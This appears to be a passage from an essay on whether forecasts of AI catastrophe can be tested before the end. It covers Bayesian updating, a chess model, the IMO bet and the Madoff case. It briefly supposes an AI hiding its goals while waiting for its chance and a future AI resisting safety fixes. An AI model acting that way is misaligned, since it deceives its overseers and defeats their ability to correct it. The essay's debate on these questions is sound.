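This answers the spokesman, but the critic has advantages that a forecaster of AI lacks. Many earlier Ponzi schemes have collapsed, and an auditor could settle the question by checking the accounts. A reader of the story also objected that far more AI experts doubt Yudkowsky's forecast than economists believe in Ponzi schemes.

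Another forecaster replied to Barnett that a theory is unfalsifiable only in relation to a rival. If a dog is in a burning room, someone who expects the fire to kill it also expects the room to get hotter. Rising heat is therefore evidence for their view over the view that the fire will go out. It doesn't favour their view over that of someone who expects the fire to grow and the dog to survive. Both people expect the same things until the last moment, so if one of their theories is untested until then, the other is too.

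An eruption would refute the forecast that a volcano will never erupt, but no number of quiet years can strictly refute the forecast that it eventually will. Quiet years count as evidence against the second forecast only if it includes a claim about timing. If it gives a 1% chance of an eruption each year, the probability of 30 quiet years is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so they reduce its odds relative to the first forecast by about a quarter. If it gives no probabilities, nobody can say how much those years should count against it.

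### How much is a sign worth?

Suppose there are two theories and we are waiting for a sign that may appear before the end. If it appears, the odds between the theories change by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the sign under theory A ÷ its probability under theory B).

If both theories give every earlier event the same probability, the fraction is always 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change them, so nothing before the end can favour one theory over the other. If A gives a sign a 60% chance and B gives it 30%, the fraction is 2, and seeing the sign doubles the odds in favour of A. Seeing four independent signs like this turns even odds into 16 to 1 (2⁴).

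A forecaster has to count the signs that fail to appear as well as those that do. Each sign has a 40% chance of being absent under A and a 70% chance under B, so each absence multiplies the odds of A by 4/7. Starting from even odds, the possible results for four signs are as follows.

| Signs that appear | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 4.6 to 1 | 82% |
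| 2 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 1 | 1 to 2.7 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 to 9.4 | 10% |

Even if A is true, all four signs appear only about 13% of the time. Someone who gave A a 1% chance beforehand should give it only about 14% after seeing all four. If the signs share a cause, so that they all appear or none do, seeing four is no stronger evidence than seeing one, and it raises even odds on A only to 2 to 1.

The rule also means that a sign can't support a theory unless its absence would have counted against the theory. A critic of the institute used this against its supporters. The critic argued that its researchers had apparently become more confident over the years, so they must have seen something their theory made more likely, and seeing the opposite should have made them less confident. The critic asked why they then denied that their theory made predictions about events before the end. One reply was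 that people can also learn by thinking, as a mathematician does when proving a theorem. This is true, but an outsider can then judge the change only by checking the reasoning.

### What an asteroid forecast includes

A participant in the same debate took a position between Barnett and his critics, arguing that a true theory of the end needn't predict everything in the middle but should usually predict something. We can work out what to look for from the theory's mechanism. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, though perhaps not what colour it is. People who predicted that Covid would infect millions within five months also had an idea of how many it would infect within two. A climate forecast for 2100 nearly always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070.

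Some forecasts predict very few early signs that anyone could check. People who believed humans would fly because birds do, for example, could say almost nothing about the stages that would come first. Another participant in the debate worried that the warning signs of an AI disaster might appear only after the last chance to prevent it. That could happen, but the lack of an early test wouldn't change how likely the disaster is, so a forecaster who is 99% sure would need to get that confidence from the argument alone.

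Testing forecasters on other questions may not show whose forecast of the end to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records. The experts generally put the long-term risks higher than the superforecasters did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers, on subjects such as renewable energy and AI test scores. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the short-term questions, which gives little reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

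### Checking a chess forecast at half-time

Chess supports the asteroid view, because anyone watching a grandmaster play a beginner can predict that an engine will show the grandmaster ahead after 20 moves.

How much a lead reveals depends on how much can still change. In a simple model, a game lasts 40 moves by each side, every move shifts the advantage by a random amount of the same typical size, and whoever is ahead at the end wins. If the players are equally strong, whoever is ahead after t moves wins with a probability of

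½ + arcsin(√(t/40))/π.

We can also give one player a small constant advantage on every move, just large enough that they win 90% of games. The last column shows how often this favourite is ahead at each stage.

| After move | Equal players: whoever is ahead goes on to win | 90% favourite is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 74% |
| 20 | 75% | 82% |
| 30 | 83% | 87% |

Suppose a spectator is unsure whether White is such a favourite or only Black's equal. An equal is ahead half the time, so seeing White ahead at move 10 multiplies the odds that White is the favourite by 0.74/0.5, or about 1.5. Seeing White win multiplies them by only 1.8, so the spectator can get much of the evidence a quarter of the way through the game. But the leads at moves 10, 20 and 30 aren't independent evidence, because a player who is ahead at one stage is often still ahead at the next.

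The size of the lead matters too. Under a formula that Lichess fitted to its players' games, a lead that an engine estimates at one pawn gives an expected score of about 59%, a three-pawn lead 75% and a five-pawn lead 86%. Real games also differ from the simple model. Many end in draws, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that in long decisive games the advantage often swings sharply only in the last few moves, which would make the position at move 30 less informative.

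The spectator also has to choose the right measure. Someone who only counts pieces will misread a queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate. An ordinary engine rates a position as if the opponent will play the best replies. If a Leela bot plays without its queen, the engine would probably still rate the bot's position as lost at move 10 in many games that the bot goes on to win.

Unlike a chess player, who can't hide the position, an AI waiting for its chance could hide its goals, so researchers may have no way to judge who is ahead that is as reliable as a chess engine's evaluation.

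### A bet about the middle

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, looked for an earlier event that they would forecast differently. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy through fast but fairly smooth growth. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He thought they would both forecast the next few years by extending the same trends. Christiano suspected they disagreed about many ordinary events, and he offered to bet on almost anything.

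Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a test in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. In early 2022 Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. A gold medal would therefore at least double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's, while a failure would reduce them by about 9% if Yudkowsky had said exactly 16%. Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his own probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

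In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. This result favours Yudkowsky, but Christiano had warned in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much. The result is evidence about how fast AI is improving, but it hardly bears on whether a superintelligence would kill people.

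The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) revealed less about AI's mathematical ability than people would have expected in 2022. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) set out beforehand what different scores would mean, and noted that a specialised Google system had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. After the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AIs could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. An AI could have solved five problems whether it had improved a little or a lot, so the gold medals were poor evidence of recent progress.

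### Checks to make in advance

A forecaster who can't predict the steps can still do several things before the end to show that the forecast has content.

- Define the outcome before the event, precisely enough that people who disagree would accept the same verdict, and give a date or a probability for each period.
- Name the mechanism that should produce the outcome whatever path events take.
- Find past cases with the same mechanism whose results are already known, including those in which the outcome didn't happen.
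- Write down what would lower your confidence, and by how much.
- Work out how often the outcome would happen anyway, in case it is so broad that the forecast can hardly fail.

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, made a forecast that does well on most of these. In 2005 he told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was very probably a Ponzi scheme. He couldn't know when it would fail, but failure is easy to define as being unable to pay clients who ask for their money. The mechanism is also clear. If a fund reports gains of 10% a year without earning anything, the amount it owes grows about fourfold in 15 years, and eventually clients ask for more than new deposits bring in. Earlier schemes had collapsed this way, though we may never hear of those that closed quietly.

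Markopolos could also check whether he was wrong, because if the fund was honest, someone must have been on the other side of its trades. He worked out that Madoff's stated strategy would have needed more options, a kind of financial contract, than existed in the whole market. Steady payments to clients were likely whether the fund was honest or fraudulent, but missing trades were close to impossible if it was honest. In December 2008 clients asked for about $7 billion, and the scheme collapsed.

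Suppose a newsletter writer warns every year that a great reckoning is coming for the stock market, without giving a date or defining a reckoning. Since 1950, large American shares have fallen by at least 20% roughly once every seven years. If such falls came at random at that rate, a writer who knew nothing would have about a 76% chance of seeing one within ten years. The writer explains that "pressure is building", and takes falling prices as a sign that the reckoning has begun and rising prices as a sign that it will be worse when it comes. The writer can't name an observation that would lower their confidence, so when a crash arrives, readers have no reason to trust the next warning more.

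Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast falls between these two. "Everyone dies" is a clear outcome and far from something that would happen anyway, and they describe how it would come about. But they give no date, and there is no past case of a superintelligence to check the forecast against. They have also said too little about what would make them less confident.

One test is how well safety methods carry over from one generation of AI to the next. Barnett and colleagues argue that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding and fixing problems, and they expect this to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such fixes to fail once an AI is strong enough to resist them. Before each new model appears, both sides could state the probability that a particular method will stop working on it. If their probabilities differed, the results would gradually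 favour one side. If they gave the same probabilities for every model that people can safely test, they would know that they disagree only about later models.
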